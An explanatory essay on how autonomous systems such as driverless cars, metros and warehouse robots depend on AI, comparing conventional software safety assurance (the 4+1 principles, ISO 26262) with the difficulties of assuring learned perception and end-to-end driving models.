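# How the dependence of autonomous systems on AI affects their safety assurance

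## What autonomous systems, AI and assurance are

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that chooses its own actions in situations it wasn't individually programmed for. Driverless taxis are the best-known example, and others include drones, uncrewed ships and delivery robots. Most of them use artificial intelligence (AI) to interpret surroundings that their designers could not have listed in advance. These systems can kill people, so someone has to justify putting them into use. Engineers call the organised evidence for that justification assurance. Assurance methods were developed for systems such as brakes, flight computers and railway signals, where people write the software's behaviour line by line. An AI component usually learns its behaviour from examples instead, and how far the older methods apply to it is still disputed.

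### Autonomy, automation and AI

Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide from the UK government's defence laboratory, defines AI as the theories and techniques that let computers do tasks that normally require human or biological intelligence. It defines autonomy as the property of a system that uses AI to determine its own course of action by making its own decisions, and an autonomous system as one whose AI components give it that property.

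Automation is narrower than autonomy. Cruise control, for example, holds a car at 100 km/h by comparing the measured speed with the chosen one and adjusting the throttle, whether or not there is an obstacle on the road ahead. Dstl distinguishes autonomous systems from highly automated ones by their ability to respond to situations that nobody anticipated. People want autonomous systems for this ability, but it also makes the systems' behaviour hard to vouch for.

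Real products often fall in between. The UK government's spectrum for defence systems has five steps, from machines that a human operates to systems that decide independently within goals that humans define. Systems in the middle carry out pre-set tasks once an operator starts them. The University of York, which maintains a body of knowledge on the subject, likewise interprets its definition flexibly to include decisions that a human and a machine share.

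Dstl's definition of autonomy includes AI, so every autonomous system depends on AI by definition. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) instead defines autonomous systems as those able to take decisions free from direct human control, without specifying the technology they use. This is the better starting point if the dependence on AI is to be established by evidence.

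### From sensors to brakes in one driverless car

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has described the design of its automated driving system (ADS) in enough detail to follow. An ADS is the hardware and software that do all the driving while the system is engaged. Suppose one of Waymo's cars is approaching a cyclist who is about to swing out around a parked van.

The car first has to sense the scene. Waymo's sixth-generation vehicle carries 13 cameras, 4 lidar units (which measure distance with laser pulses), 6 radars and external microphones, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away (Waymo, 2024). Even at this stage, Waymo uses small learned models to extract more information from each sensor and to adjust how the sensors perform (Waymo, 2026).

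The system next interprets the sensor data. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one neural network fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs a list of objects and their attributes, here a bicycle with a rider and a stationary van. It also outputs embeddings, long strings of numbers that summarise the scene for later networks and are not readable by people. A second, slower network, a vision-language model trained with the help of Google's Gemini, handles rare scenes that need background knowledge. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where the right response is to turn round or take another route even though the lanes may be physically clear.

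A further network takes both sets of outputs, predicts how the other road users will move, and generates a trajectory, which is a planned path for the car over the next few seconds. In the example, the trajectory might slow the car and leave the cyclist room. A separate validation layer on board checks the trajectory, and control software then turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. The machinery that carries out these commands is much the same as in any modern car. The cycle repeats continuously as the cyclist moves.

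The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, including the roads, weather, speeds and areas. Dstl gives the example of a vehicle designed for American Interstates, which nobody should expect to perform well on British country roads. A developer therefore has to show that the vehicle drives safely inside its domain, and that it detects when it leaves that domain and responds safely.

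### How a learned component is made

To build a network that estimates the probability that a patch of a camera image contains a pedestrian, for example, developers start with data, perhaps millions of images. People or other software label each image 1 if it contains a pedestrian and 0 if it doesn't. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random.

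The developers then choose a loss function, a formula that scores how bad each answer is. A common choice for this task is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the image shows a pedestrian and the network gives 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over all N examples small:

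L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f the network and ℓ the loss on one example. The training program calculates which direction to change each weight to lower L, moves every weight a small step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. The information about what a pedestrian looks like comes from the examples, not from a written description, which is why Dstl describes training data as a partial expression of the requirements.

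Choices at every stage affect safety. A model trained on wrong labels learns wrong answers, so a careful developer has several people label the same images and looks for disagreements. The loss function has to reflect which errors matter most. In Dstl's example, mistaking a stop sign for a 50 mph limit is far worse than most confusions between signs. A loss function that scores all errors equally will not steer training away from this error in particular.

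Developers test the network on data that they held back from training. A network can fit the peculiarities of its training images so closely that it does worse on new ones, a fault known as overfitting, which a test on the training images would not reveal. The held-out test can also miss this fault if developers keep adjusting the network until it scores well on one particular test set. Even without such adjustment, a good score is evidence only about inputs that resemble the test data. It does not show how the network would respond to a pedestrian in a costume, or to fog, if the data included neither.

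Waymo trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a car, and then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their performance. It also uses reinforcement learning, in which the driving model acts inside a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. Another program flags poor driving in records of real journeys, and the company generates better alternatives as new training data. The component on the road is therefore one version in a series. Dstl advises testing again whenever the data, the algorithm or the hardware changes. The hardware routinely changes when a model moves from the training machines to a vehicle, whose computer may represent numbers less precisely.

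### What assurance consists of

Dstl defines assurance as providing a compelling case that a system or algorithm is trustworthy. Assurance gives the people who must decide on a system's use a reasoned level of confidence, but it does not guarantee safety. It should include the results of serious attempts to make the system fail. Dstl believes that anyone who has found no negative evidence probably has not looked hard enough.

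A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Hawkins and colleagues outline the top-level claims of one for an autonomous system. The main claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two claims support it, that the system is safe within its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside it. The first of these depends on claims that the developers have identified the hazardous scenarios, specified behaviour that deals with them, and produced a design that meets the specification. A reviewer can challenge any step in this argument. The meaning of "sufficiently safe" is also disputed, and Hawkins and colleagues assume that someone else has already supplied an acceptable definition.

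Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks it against what its users need. Software can pass verification and still fail validation, sometimes with fatal results. Assurance uses two kinds of evidence. Process evidence covers the methods, reviews and records used in developing the system. Product evidence comes from the finished system, mostly through testing and service experience. A good process can still produce a bad product, and a test covers only the situations it includes, so safety cases normally use both kinds.

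The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk, which combines the likelihood of a failure with the severity of its consequences, and on exposure to that risk. Suppose a model of self-driving car fails dangerously once in a million operating hours. Ten experimental cars running for 100 hours each would produce 0.001 such failures on average. Ten thousand taxis of the same model running 3,000 hours a year would produce 30 a year, so the taxi fleet needs far stronger evidence.

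### The 4+1 principles of conventional software assurance

Conventional software is software whose behaviour people write and can trace to stated requirements. Each industry has its own standards for it, with different terms and recommendations. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly argue that the same "4+1" principles underlie all these standards, with four principles and one more that applies across them.

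The first principle is that developers must write safety requirements covering the ways software could contribute to a hazard. General demands for correctness are too vague. For example, some infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients, registered a single keystroke as several, so a rate of 10 mL per hour became 100. An engineer who anticipates this failure can write a requirement against it and test for it.

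The second is that the intent of a requirement must survive as engineers break it down into detail. That intent was lost in the software of an Airbus A320 that crashed while landing at Warsaw in 1993. The high-level requirement was sound, and said that spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, must not deploy in the air. The software treated the aircraft as on the ground only when each main landing gear carried a load of more than 12 tons or, for the spoilers alone, when the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked, with its weight on one side, and its wheel skated over a flooded runway without spinning up. Neither condition held, the pilots had no manual override, and the aircraft ran into an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The software had met its specification, so verification alone would not have revealed the problem.

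Third, somebody must show that the software satisfies the requirements. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in 1999 because a software error shut down its descent engines too early. Testing had not adequately covered brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. Hawkins and colleagues recommend combining tests, expert review and mathematical proof, since each has gaps.

The fourth principle concerns dangerous behaviour that arises from the design and that the requirements don't cover. In 2005, for example, a Boeing 777 flying out of Perth produced false warnings and erratic autopilot commands. One accelerometer had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it. But after a restart the software stopped treating it as faulty, and when the backup also failed, the software used the broken accelerometer's data again.

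The "+1" principle is that confidence in meeting the other four must be in proportion to the software's contribution to risk. The 777's main flight computer had no fallback, so it needed the highest level of assurance, with triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, an independent hard-wired system backs up the computerised reactor protection system, so the engineers could accept somewhat less assurance for the software. All five principles assume that someone can state the required behaviour, which is difficult for learned components.

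### One braking requirement, from hazard to test

*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) works through the early stages of the method for the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. It follows ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and identifies nine hazards, eight safety goals and 198 requirements.

The hazard is that the car does not respond to braking. ISO 26262 grades a hazard by severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3, where C3 means that the people involved can hardly prevent the harm). For a driver braking hard in heavy traffic at 40 to 100 km/h, the analysts chose S3, because people could die; E4, because the situation is common; and C3. That yields Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, the most demanding of four levels. The standard's table in effect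 adds the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Choosing the classes takes judgement, and for another hazard, unintended acceleration, the analysts could not agree whether controllability was C2 or C3, a difference of one ASIL level.

The safety goal derived from the hazard is to prevent insufficient braking and loss of braking under all operating conditions. The analysts then looked for faults that could violate this goal. Antilock brakes release pressure at a wheel that is about to lock, so a faulty wheel speed sensor can make the controller release pressure for too long. This led to a more detailed requirement that diagnostics detect a sensor whose reading is stuck or out of range. Another requirement is that the system enter a safe state within a set time of detecting a critical failure.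 Manufacturers choose this time limit, typically around 150 to 250 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels four to seven metres.

Becker and colleagues stop before writing any code, because code depends on the manufacturer's design. To implement the requirement, a programmer might then write a rule that switches off the antilock function and lights a warning lamp if one sensor's reading stays fixed while the other three wheels slow down. The rule would carry the requirement's reference number, so a reviewer could trace the code back to the hazard or the hazard forward to the code.

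In the test, the driver brakes hard at 100 to 130 km/h while engineers simulate a short circuit in the sensor. The system passes if it detects the fault, still supplies appropriate braking force, enters a safe state and alerts the driver.

ISO 26262 is an adaptation of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. The aviation standard for airborne software is DO-178C. All three require developers to trace requirements through the design and show that the software satisfies them, and the DO-178 family particularly emphasises testing. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the standards grade rigour differently. IEC 61508 sets its integrity levels by how much risk reduction a function must deliver, the aviation standard considers mainly the severity of a failure, and ISO 26262 also considers whether people could still control the vehicle. ISO 26262 concerns hazards from malfunctioning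 electronics, so it largely excludes cases where a car fails to recognise a pedestrian even though all its parts work as designed.

The standards are weakest on the second and fourth principles. They require links between one level of requirements and the next, but put little emphasis on recording why the lower level preserves the intent of the upper one, which was the failure at Warsaw. They also treat hazard analysis as a whole-system activity. DO-178C lets programmers report a safety problem that emerges during development, but does not explicitly require them to look for one.

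## How much of autonomy depends on AI: evidence from system designs

Dstl calls AI the key technology that lets autonomous systems operate in complex environments. This could be a claim about what the words mean, what engineers can build, or how existing machines work. Each reading needs different evidence and has different consequences for assurance.

### Three versions of the claim

If the statement is a definition, it is true but uninformative, because Dstl includes AI in its meaning of autonomy. Other definitions leave open whether autonomy requires AI. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), a framework for classifying AI systems, defines autonomy as the capacity to accomplish objectives independently of human operational control. A driverless train could meet that definition with no AI on board. *INSYTE* also quotes the EU AI Act, which defines an AI system partly by its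 "varying levels of autonomy". Using both the Act's definition of AI and Dstl's definition of autonomy would be circular, since each term would be defined by the other.

AI also includes more than machine learning. Dstl's definition would cover a long list of hand-written rules for overtaking. A reviewer can trace such rules to requirements, as in the braking example, so the main concern for assurance is how much a system depends on learned components.

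The empirical version of the claim is that nobody can make a machine cope with an open environment, such as a city street, without learned components. One working counterexample would refute it. The architectural version concerns how much a particular design relies on learned components for safety-critical work. Even if the empirical claim is true, engineers could still build a machine in which a learned component's mistakes seldom hurt anyone.

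### Trains and aircraft that manage without learning

*The journey to an autonomous transport system* (National Engineering Policy Centre, 2020) notes that the Docklands Light Railway in London has run without a driver since 1987. A member of staff travels on each of its trains, but trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, need no staff on board. Both lines predate the neural networks that made image recognition reliable.

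They can do this because a train's main safety question comes down to a few measured numbers. A train moving at speed v, with a reaction delay t and a braking rate a, needs a stopping distance of

d = vt + v²/2a

A train travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, needs 40 + 200 = 240 metres to stop. The signalling system tracks where the other trains are. If the clear track ahead is shorter than the stopping distance plus a margin, the computer applies the brakes, which is a rule that a programmer can write and a reviewer can check.

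The railway's surroundings also reduce what the software has to do. Rails remove the need to steer, and signalling removes the need to detect other vehicles. Tunnels, fences and glass platform doors keep people off the track, so the train does not have to recognise them. If someone climbs a fence, the braking rule above does not respond unless the railway has installed a separate intrusion detector. On several London Underground lines, according to the National Engineering Policy Centre, software starts and stops the trains while a human operator decides when it is safe to close the doors. A person therefore still watches the crowd, which is the least controlled part of the journey.

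For automatic landing, the airport transmits one radio beam along the runway's centreline and another along the correct angle of descent. The autopilot measures how far the aircraft has strayed from each beam and steers to reduce the error. Near the ground, it uses a radio altimeter to time when it raises the nose. It does not detect obstacles on the runway. Air traffic controllers keep the runway clear, and pilots supervise. In January 2020 Airbus reported an automated take-off in which the aircraft located the runway with onboard image recognition instead of the airport's radio beam.

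Conventional software of this kind takes time to assure. The National Engineering Policy Centre reported an eight-week software development cycle in rail, followed by 17 weeks of work on functional safety. Developers of self-driving cars could change the software on a test fleet in six hours. The comparison favours self-driving cars, because a test fleet has safety drivers while a railway in service carries the public, but it still shows how differently the two industries work.

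The National Engineering Policy Centre distinguishes existing automation from autonomy by saying that automation is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. I don't think that is quite the right distinction, since a trained network with fixed weights will also normally give the same output for the same image.

 

A person wrote the train's braking rule and can explain why it is right, but the network's rule for telling pedestrians from lamp posts came from training.

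Trains and automatic landing therefore show that unattended operation doesn't require AI. They don't refute the empirical claim, because their owners control the site, whereas nobody can keep cyclists off a city's streets. The evidence for that claim is how earlier systems performed. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, found that driving systems with hand-crafted rules and interfaces did well in structured environments but often broke down in complex or rare situations. One reason, according to Porter and colleagues, is that people perform some tasks using tacit knowledge that they can't write down. A programmer who tried to describe a pedestrian in terms of pixels would have to allow for umbrellas, wheelchairs and people half hidden by vans. This makes a strong case that perception needs learning, though it doesn't prove it. The case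 is weaker for planning, where engineers wrote workable rules for years.

### Learned perception with hand-written planning

In a modular design, engineers build perception, prediction, planning and control as separate parts with specified interfaces. A common version uses neural networks for perception and hand-written rules for planning. Porter and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency braking component of this type. Learned models detect vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and a rule applies the brakes if the time to collision (the distance to the object divided by the closing speed) falls below a threshold.

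Suppose a rule brakes the car when the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and the car is closing at 10 metres per second on a cyclist 18 metres ahead. The time to collision is 1.8 seconds, so the car should brake. If the network places the cyclist at 25 metres, the calculated time is 2.5 seconds and the car does not brake. If the network misses the cyclist, no time is calculated and the car does not brake either. The rule is correct in all these cases, but it does not help when the network gives it a wrong distance or none. Porter and colleagues class the component as mostly rule-based, which fairly describes its code, but the proportion of hand-written code is a poor guide to how far safety depends on the learned part.

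The design makes faults easier to find. After a near miss with a cyclist, an engineer can check the recorded list of detected objects. If the cyclist is missing from the list, perception failed. If the cyclist is there, the fault is in a later stage of the system.

The interfaces that make this possible also lose information. The object list might record a cyclist moving at 4 metres per second but omit the glance over the shoulder that would warn a human driver. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the scores used to improve perception may be only weakly related to good planning. A simple detection score, for example, counts missing a parked car in a side street as heavily as missing a cyclist straight ahead. Errors also build up from one module to the next, which *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues,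 2026) gives as a main reason for the move towards joint training.

### Waymo's shared model

Waymo started with many specialised models, including separate ones for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, this arrangement became impossible to maintain at scale, and the company moved to fewer, larger models. Its foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to several tasks, now underlies its driving software, simulator and automated critic.

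The parts of this model pass each other both embeddings (the unreadable strings of numbers described earlier) and structured output that people can read, such as objects, their attributes and a graph of how the lanes connect.

Embeddings allow developers to train the whole chain together. Suppose a perception network with weights θ turns sensor data into an embedding z, a planning network turns z into a path a, and a loss L scores the path. Training changes θ according to

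∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂a · ∂a/∂z · ∂z/∂θ

The middle factor measures how the path changes when the embedding changes. Training uses it to correct the perception weights when the path is bad, so perception can learn to keep details that planning needs, such as the cyclist's glance. If there is a hand-written threshold between perception and planning, the output jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so the middle factor is zero almost everywhere and training gets no useful signal through it.

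Engineers can check the structured outputs, which Waymo uses to validate planned paths on board, run simulations efficiently and score driving. But these outputs are an incomplete record because the planning network also receives the embeddings. A log could list the cyclist correctly even if something unreadable in the embeddings led to a bad path.

Waymo keeps its vision-language model in an advisory role. The company found that such models reason well about unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, but are too slow for real-time control and poor at spatial reasoning. The car also uses detailed maps prepared in advance, so it has the permanent layout before it arrives and can devote more computing to whatever has changed.

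Waymo's car relies heavily on machine learning, from perception through to proposing a path, though people often describe it as modular in contrast to Tesla's end-to-end system.

### End-to-end and vision-language-action models

Guan and colleagues consider "end-to-end" an overloaded term. In its narrowest sense, it means a network that turns camera images directly into steering, as PilotNet did in 2016 after training on human driving. Most recent research systems keep more structure. UniAD (2023), for example, includes detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but its developers trained them all to support the final plan. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end if its developers optimise the whole path from inputs to driving, regardless of its internal structure. Waymo's foundation model fits that definition, although Waymo rejects "pure" end-to-end driving, from raw pixels to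 steering commands.

The form of the network's output affects how much a separate program can check. Hu and colleagues describe direct control as three numbers for the present moment: the steering angle, throttle and brake. The alternative is a list of waypoints, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, which are the car's intended positions at successive times. A separate program can compare waypoints with the lane edges and the cyclist's predicted position. It can check much less from a single steering angle, because the car's position in three seconds depends on commands the network has not yet issued.

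Joint training also has problems. Guan and colleagues point out that when a unified model fails, engineers may struggle to tell which part was responsible. The network can also learn shortcuts. A car that is slowing down usually keeps slowing down, so a network can predict a human driver's next action quite well from the car's speed while making little use of the cameras. Finally, the training data for a network that imitates good drivers contains few examples of recovery from mistakes, so if the car drifts towards the kerb, the network's next output may be worse.

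Vision-language-action models add a language model to the chain from sensor data to action. Hu and colleagues write their general form as a = H(F(x; θ)), where x is the sensor data and any instructions in words, F is a vision-language model with weights θ, and H converts its internal result into an action, a. Some designs do everything in one model. Others use the language model for slow deliberation and have a faster planner choose the path, which lets the planner enforce physical limits. Waymo's design resembles the second type.

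Developers hope that these models will handle rare scenes better and produce explanations of their actions. Guan and colleagues list a mismatch between explanation and action among the known risks. For example, a model could output the sentence "slowing for the cyclist" with a planned path along which the vehicle does not slow down. Even when the two agree, the sentence does not establish what caused the model to output that path, so explanations need to be used carefully as evidence.

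### Waymo's case against pure end-to-end driving, and the replies

Waymo's main objection to pure end-to-end networks is that engineers can't easily find out how they reach a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, made the safety argument in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*: "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". Such an error is more serious in a car than in a chatbot, whose user can ask again. Thirumalai said that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates.

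Waymo has more driverless experience than its rivals, so its view deserves weight, but its post gives no measurements that compare the two designs. The company cites its safety record. However, its cars combine lidar, radar, detailed maps, structured outputs and an independent validation layer, so the record doesn't show how much the structured outputs contribute. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with a long head start, and that rapid progress in AI could still make a faster route possible.

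Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, made the opposing case in October 2025. *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (wallstreetcn, 2025) summarises it as treating driving as an AI problem instead of having countless engineers write rules. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, by the blogger qwagrox, reproduces his reasons: "codifying human values is incredibly difficult", learning them from data is easier, and the interface between perception, prediction and planning is ill-defined. Elluswamy conceded that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at the start.

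Elluswamy's example, which Teslarati reports, is a puddle that a car can avoid only by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. A rule for this would have to specify how much risk is worth taking to avoid splashing or discomfort, for every combination of puddle, speed and visibility. Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophers' puzzle about choosing between harms, and argues that a network trained on human driving learns human values.

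The puddle example supports learning the trade-off, but it is weaker support for removing every readable output, since a jointly trained system can learn the same trade-off and still report the puddle, the lane and the planned path. Xu and colleagues warn that human driving demonstrations are often noisy and can contain poor behaviour. A network that learns how people judge puddles may also learn their bad habits at stop signs.

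Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, has used end-to-end learning for longer than Tesla. Fortune (2025) reports that Elon Musk was not persuaded when he first heard of Wayve's approach, and that Tesla chose separate rule-based modules before switching to end-to-end learning. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, gives a commercial reason for the approach in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Wayve serves many vehicles and applications, and wants to "amortize our costs over one large intelligence" instead of building a network for each. But Kendall also accepts that more data alone will not remove hallucinations, and says that the architecture has to be functionally safe and support a safety case.

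Kendall and Waymo agree more on this point than the public argument suggests. They still disagree about which sensors and maps a car needs, and which intermediate results it should expose for checking. Drawing on the research literature, Guan and colleagues similarly think the useful question is where to place the interfaces that must stay stable for safety and debugging.

### Rating a metro and two cars

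Single scales of autonomy do not show how much a system depends on AI. The best-known scale, from the engineering body SAE, runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and depends largely on what the human driver still has to do. A car with a supervising driver is Level 2 whether its software consists of simple rules or a single very large neural network. Porter and colleagues warn that the low number can make such a car look low-risk.

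The INSYTE framework rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, which allows 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, combinations. The INSYTE paper rates three hypothetical driving components, but not a metro or a complete car. The illustrative ratings below apply INSYTE's level descriptions to three whole systems. The robotaxi uses learned perception and mainly rule-based planning.

| Dimension | Unattended metro | Modular robotaxi | End-to-end car, supervised |
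|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification (behaviour that nobody wrote down) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Adaptiveness (coping with uncertainty and change) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth (range of tasks) | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Depth (complexity of tasks) | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Environmental diversity | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Environmental dynamism (speed and size of changes) | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Independence from intervention | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Independence from oversight | 1 | 2 | 0 |

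Several of these levels are debatable. The end-to-end car gets 4 for underspecification if recorded human driving counts as unlabelled data, and 3 if each recorded action counts as a label. Porter and colleagues suggest taking the higher level in doubtful cases, to avoid underestimating risk. Both cars get 4 for adaptiveness, assuming their networks do not keep learning while driving.

The metro needs as little intervention as the robotaxi but has no learned behaviour. Its surroundings differ from those of both cars, which fits the empirical claim that open environments create the need for learning. The supervised car has the lowest scores for independence and the highest for underspecification. If Tesla removes the supervising driver, as Elluswamy said in early 2026 it had done in Austin, Texas, the last two scores rise to about the robotaxi's level even if the network stays the same. Another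 safety measure then has to replace the driver.

Sixteen people evaluated INSYTE, and 15 thought it could be useful in their work, but nobody tested whether its ratings predict accidents or how much evidence a system needs. It also has no dimension for whether people can inspect intermediate results or whether an independent part can stop a bad action, so two cars with identical ratings could differ in both respects.

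### Dependence for function and dependence for safety

A more direct test is to assume that a learned component gives a dangerously wrong answer and trace what happens. A warehouse robot might use a neural network to choose its route, while a simple laser scanner cuts the motors whenever anything comes within a metre. At walking pace, the robot relies on the scanner rather than the network to avoid hurting people, though it still needs the network to do its job. Dstl recommends this arrangement where nobody can make a compelling case for the AI itself. Like the hard-wired backup at Sizewell B, the monitor reduces the confidence needed in the learned component, but frequent stops would make the robot much less useful.

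The same method works badly on a street. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a half-second delay needs about 21 metres to stop. A scanner that braked for anything within 21 metres would halt the car for every parked van and every pedestrian on the pavement. To be usable, the check has to distinguish objects that will enter the car's path from those that won't, which requires solving the same perception and prediction problems that led engineers to use machine learning.

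Road vehicles tend to depend on learned components for safety as well as function, in both modular and end-to-end designs. End-to-end training extends that dependence from perception into planning, and can remove the readable outputs that help engineers find a fault. The dependence that matters for assurance is on learned outputs that can cause harm when they are wrong, with no independently assured component to prevent it. A safety case has to justify confidence in those outputs directly, starting by stating what they should be.

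## Requirements and safety cases when behaviour is learned

For the braking system described earlier, analysts could state what the car must do when a wheel speed sensor fails, and a programmer could turn that into a rule. Nobody has managed this for "recognise a pedestrian". A definition in terms of pixels would have to include people who are carrying umbrellas, using wheelchairs, half hidden or lying in the road, and exclude posters, statues and reflections in shop windows.

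Developers leave part of the definition of terms such as "pedestrian" to the training data. If image labellers mark scooter riders as pedestrians, the network will probably learn to do the same, even if nobody wrote down a decision about scooters. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, accept that this vagueness is part of machine learning's appeal, but warn that it makes rare events hard to assure. For example, a safety case has to cover a person lying in the road, but the training data may contain hardly any examples.

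### The semantic gap

Burton, Habli, Lawton and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call this problem the semantic gap, which arises where the normal conditions for completely specifying a system's intended function are absent. Fraunhofer IKS (2022), a German research institute, describes it as the difference between the function people intend and the one they specify. The institute lists three causes: the system's surroundings are complex and unpredictable, the system itself is too, and people are handing over more decisions to it.

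Society can tell a human driver to take care near crossings and let the driver judge what that means, because the driver will be held responsible. When a computer takes over the driving, somebody has to decide at the design stage how slowly the car should go and how much certainty to require that the crossing is empty.

The semantic gap leads to assurance uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a safety argument's conclusion is true even if all its evidence is genuine. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in 99% of 10,000 test images. The standard error of that figure is √(0.99 × 0.01 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points, so the random choice of images adds little uncertainty. Testing on ten times as many images of the same kind would not resolve the larger doubts: the images may not resemble the streets where the car will drive, some labels may be wrong, and the missed pedestrians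 may be mostly children.

*Closing the Gaps*, a Fraunhofer IKS white paper, traces complexity and the uncertainty it causes through three layers: technical and human factors, management and operations, and governance and regulation. A wrong label, for example, is a technical problem, while a rushed release is a management one. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) also start from the causes of uncertainty, and look for additions to conventional methods that would bring AI-based systems closer to the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. They conclude that combining these additions "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

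### The 4+1 principles applied to a pedestrian detector

Each of the 4+1 principles of conventional software assurance runs into trouble with a learned pedestrian detector, though some run into more than others.

Learning behaviour from data least affects the principle that requirements must address the software's contribution to hazards. An engineer can still identify the hazard of hitting someone at a crossing and write a requirement to detect people there. But the requirement's meaning now depends partly on the images in the data. To judge whether it is adequate, a reviewer has to check both the written requirement and what is labelled as a person in those images.

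Engineers must also preserve a requirement's intent as they break it down into detail, but they can't trace it all the way through when behaviour is learned. In the braking example, a reference number could link the hazard to a line of code. For the detector, the links go from the hazard to the requirement to the dataset and stop there. An engineer can list the wheelchair users in the training images and test the finished network on others, but usually can't point to the weights that implement "include wheelchair users". A network also has no written conditions that investigators could read to see what was wrong, as they could with the two landing conditions after the Warsaw crash.

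It is harder to show that learned software meets its requirements because testers can't generalise from a few well-chosen tests. If a rule brakes the car when the time to collision is below 2 seconds, testers can learn a lot from tests at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 seconds, since anyone reading the code can see that there is no other threshold. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts a car's stopping distance. Testers try it at evenly spaced values of temperature, humidity and precipitation, and it is safe at all but three isolated points, which nobody could have predicted by inspecting the network.

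The aviation standard DO-178C requires developers of critical software to measure code coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. This measure is also of little use for neural networks, because processing a single photograph runs nearly all of a network's code, so one test could give almost complete coverage. Researchers have proposed measuring how many of the network's artificial neurons the tests activate, but Hawkins and colleagues note that this is not strictly analogous to code coverage.

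The fourth principle requires developers to look for dangerous behaviour that the design itself introduces. For example, if most people in the training images are on zebra crossings, the network may learn to rely on the white stripes and miss someone who crosses elsewhere. No requirement mentions stripes and no engineer chose to use them, so a review of the design documents will not reveal the problem. Testing might reveal it, but retraining the network with more images may not fix it. Retraining also changes weights throughout the network, which can make it worse at something else.

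Confidence should be in proportion to risk. ISO 26262 recommends stricter methods for higher integrity levels, based on long experience with conventional software. Developers of a learned detector can collect more data and make testing more independent when the risk is higher, but there is no accepted rule for how many labelled images Level D requires.

### Whether conventional assurance survives

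Some of the York researchers who develop methods for learned components think the older framework is sound. *The Safety of Autonomy*, by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, says autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", although engineers must supplement those processes, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. The hazard of hitting a pedestrian and the physics of stopping are the same whatever software is driving. Conventional software also had a semantic gap, as the Warsaw crash showed.

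Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI departs more sharply from the assumptions of classical safety cases, which depend on predictable components, a fixed specification and a design that stays the same after approval. AI developers discover what a system can do after training it. They often have no agreed right answer to test against, so they rely on comparisons, such as whether the system is "no worse than" an existing one. The supplier of a language model may also update it without telling the companies that built products on it.

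Lee and colleagues write mainly about generative AI, and only part of this applies to cars. A carmaker that trains its own detector can freeze the weights at release, but it will still discover some of the detector's behaviour after training, as with the white stripes, and will still need comparisons with human drivers.

The short test that governments use to license human drivers would not be enough for a network, even though nobody can specify how a human recognises a pedestrian either. The test is enough for humans because an examiner can assume a great deal about them. For example, the examiner doesn't need to check that someone who stops for an adult in a red coat will also stop for one in a green coat, but nobody is entitled to assume this about a network.

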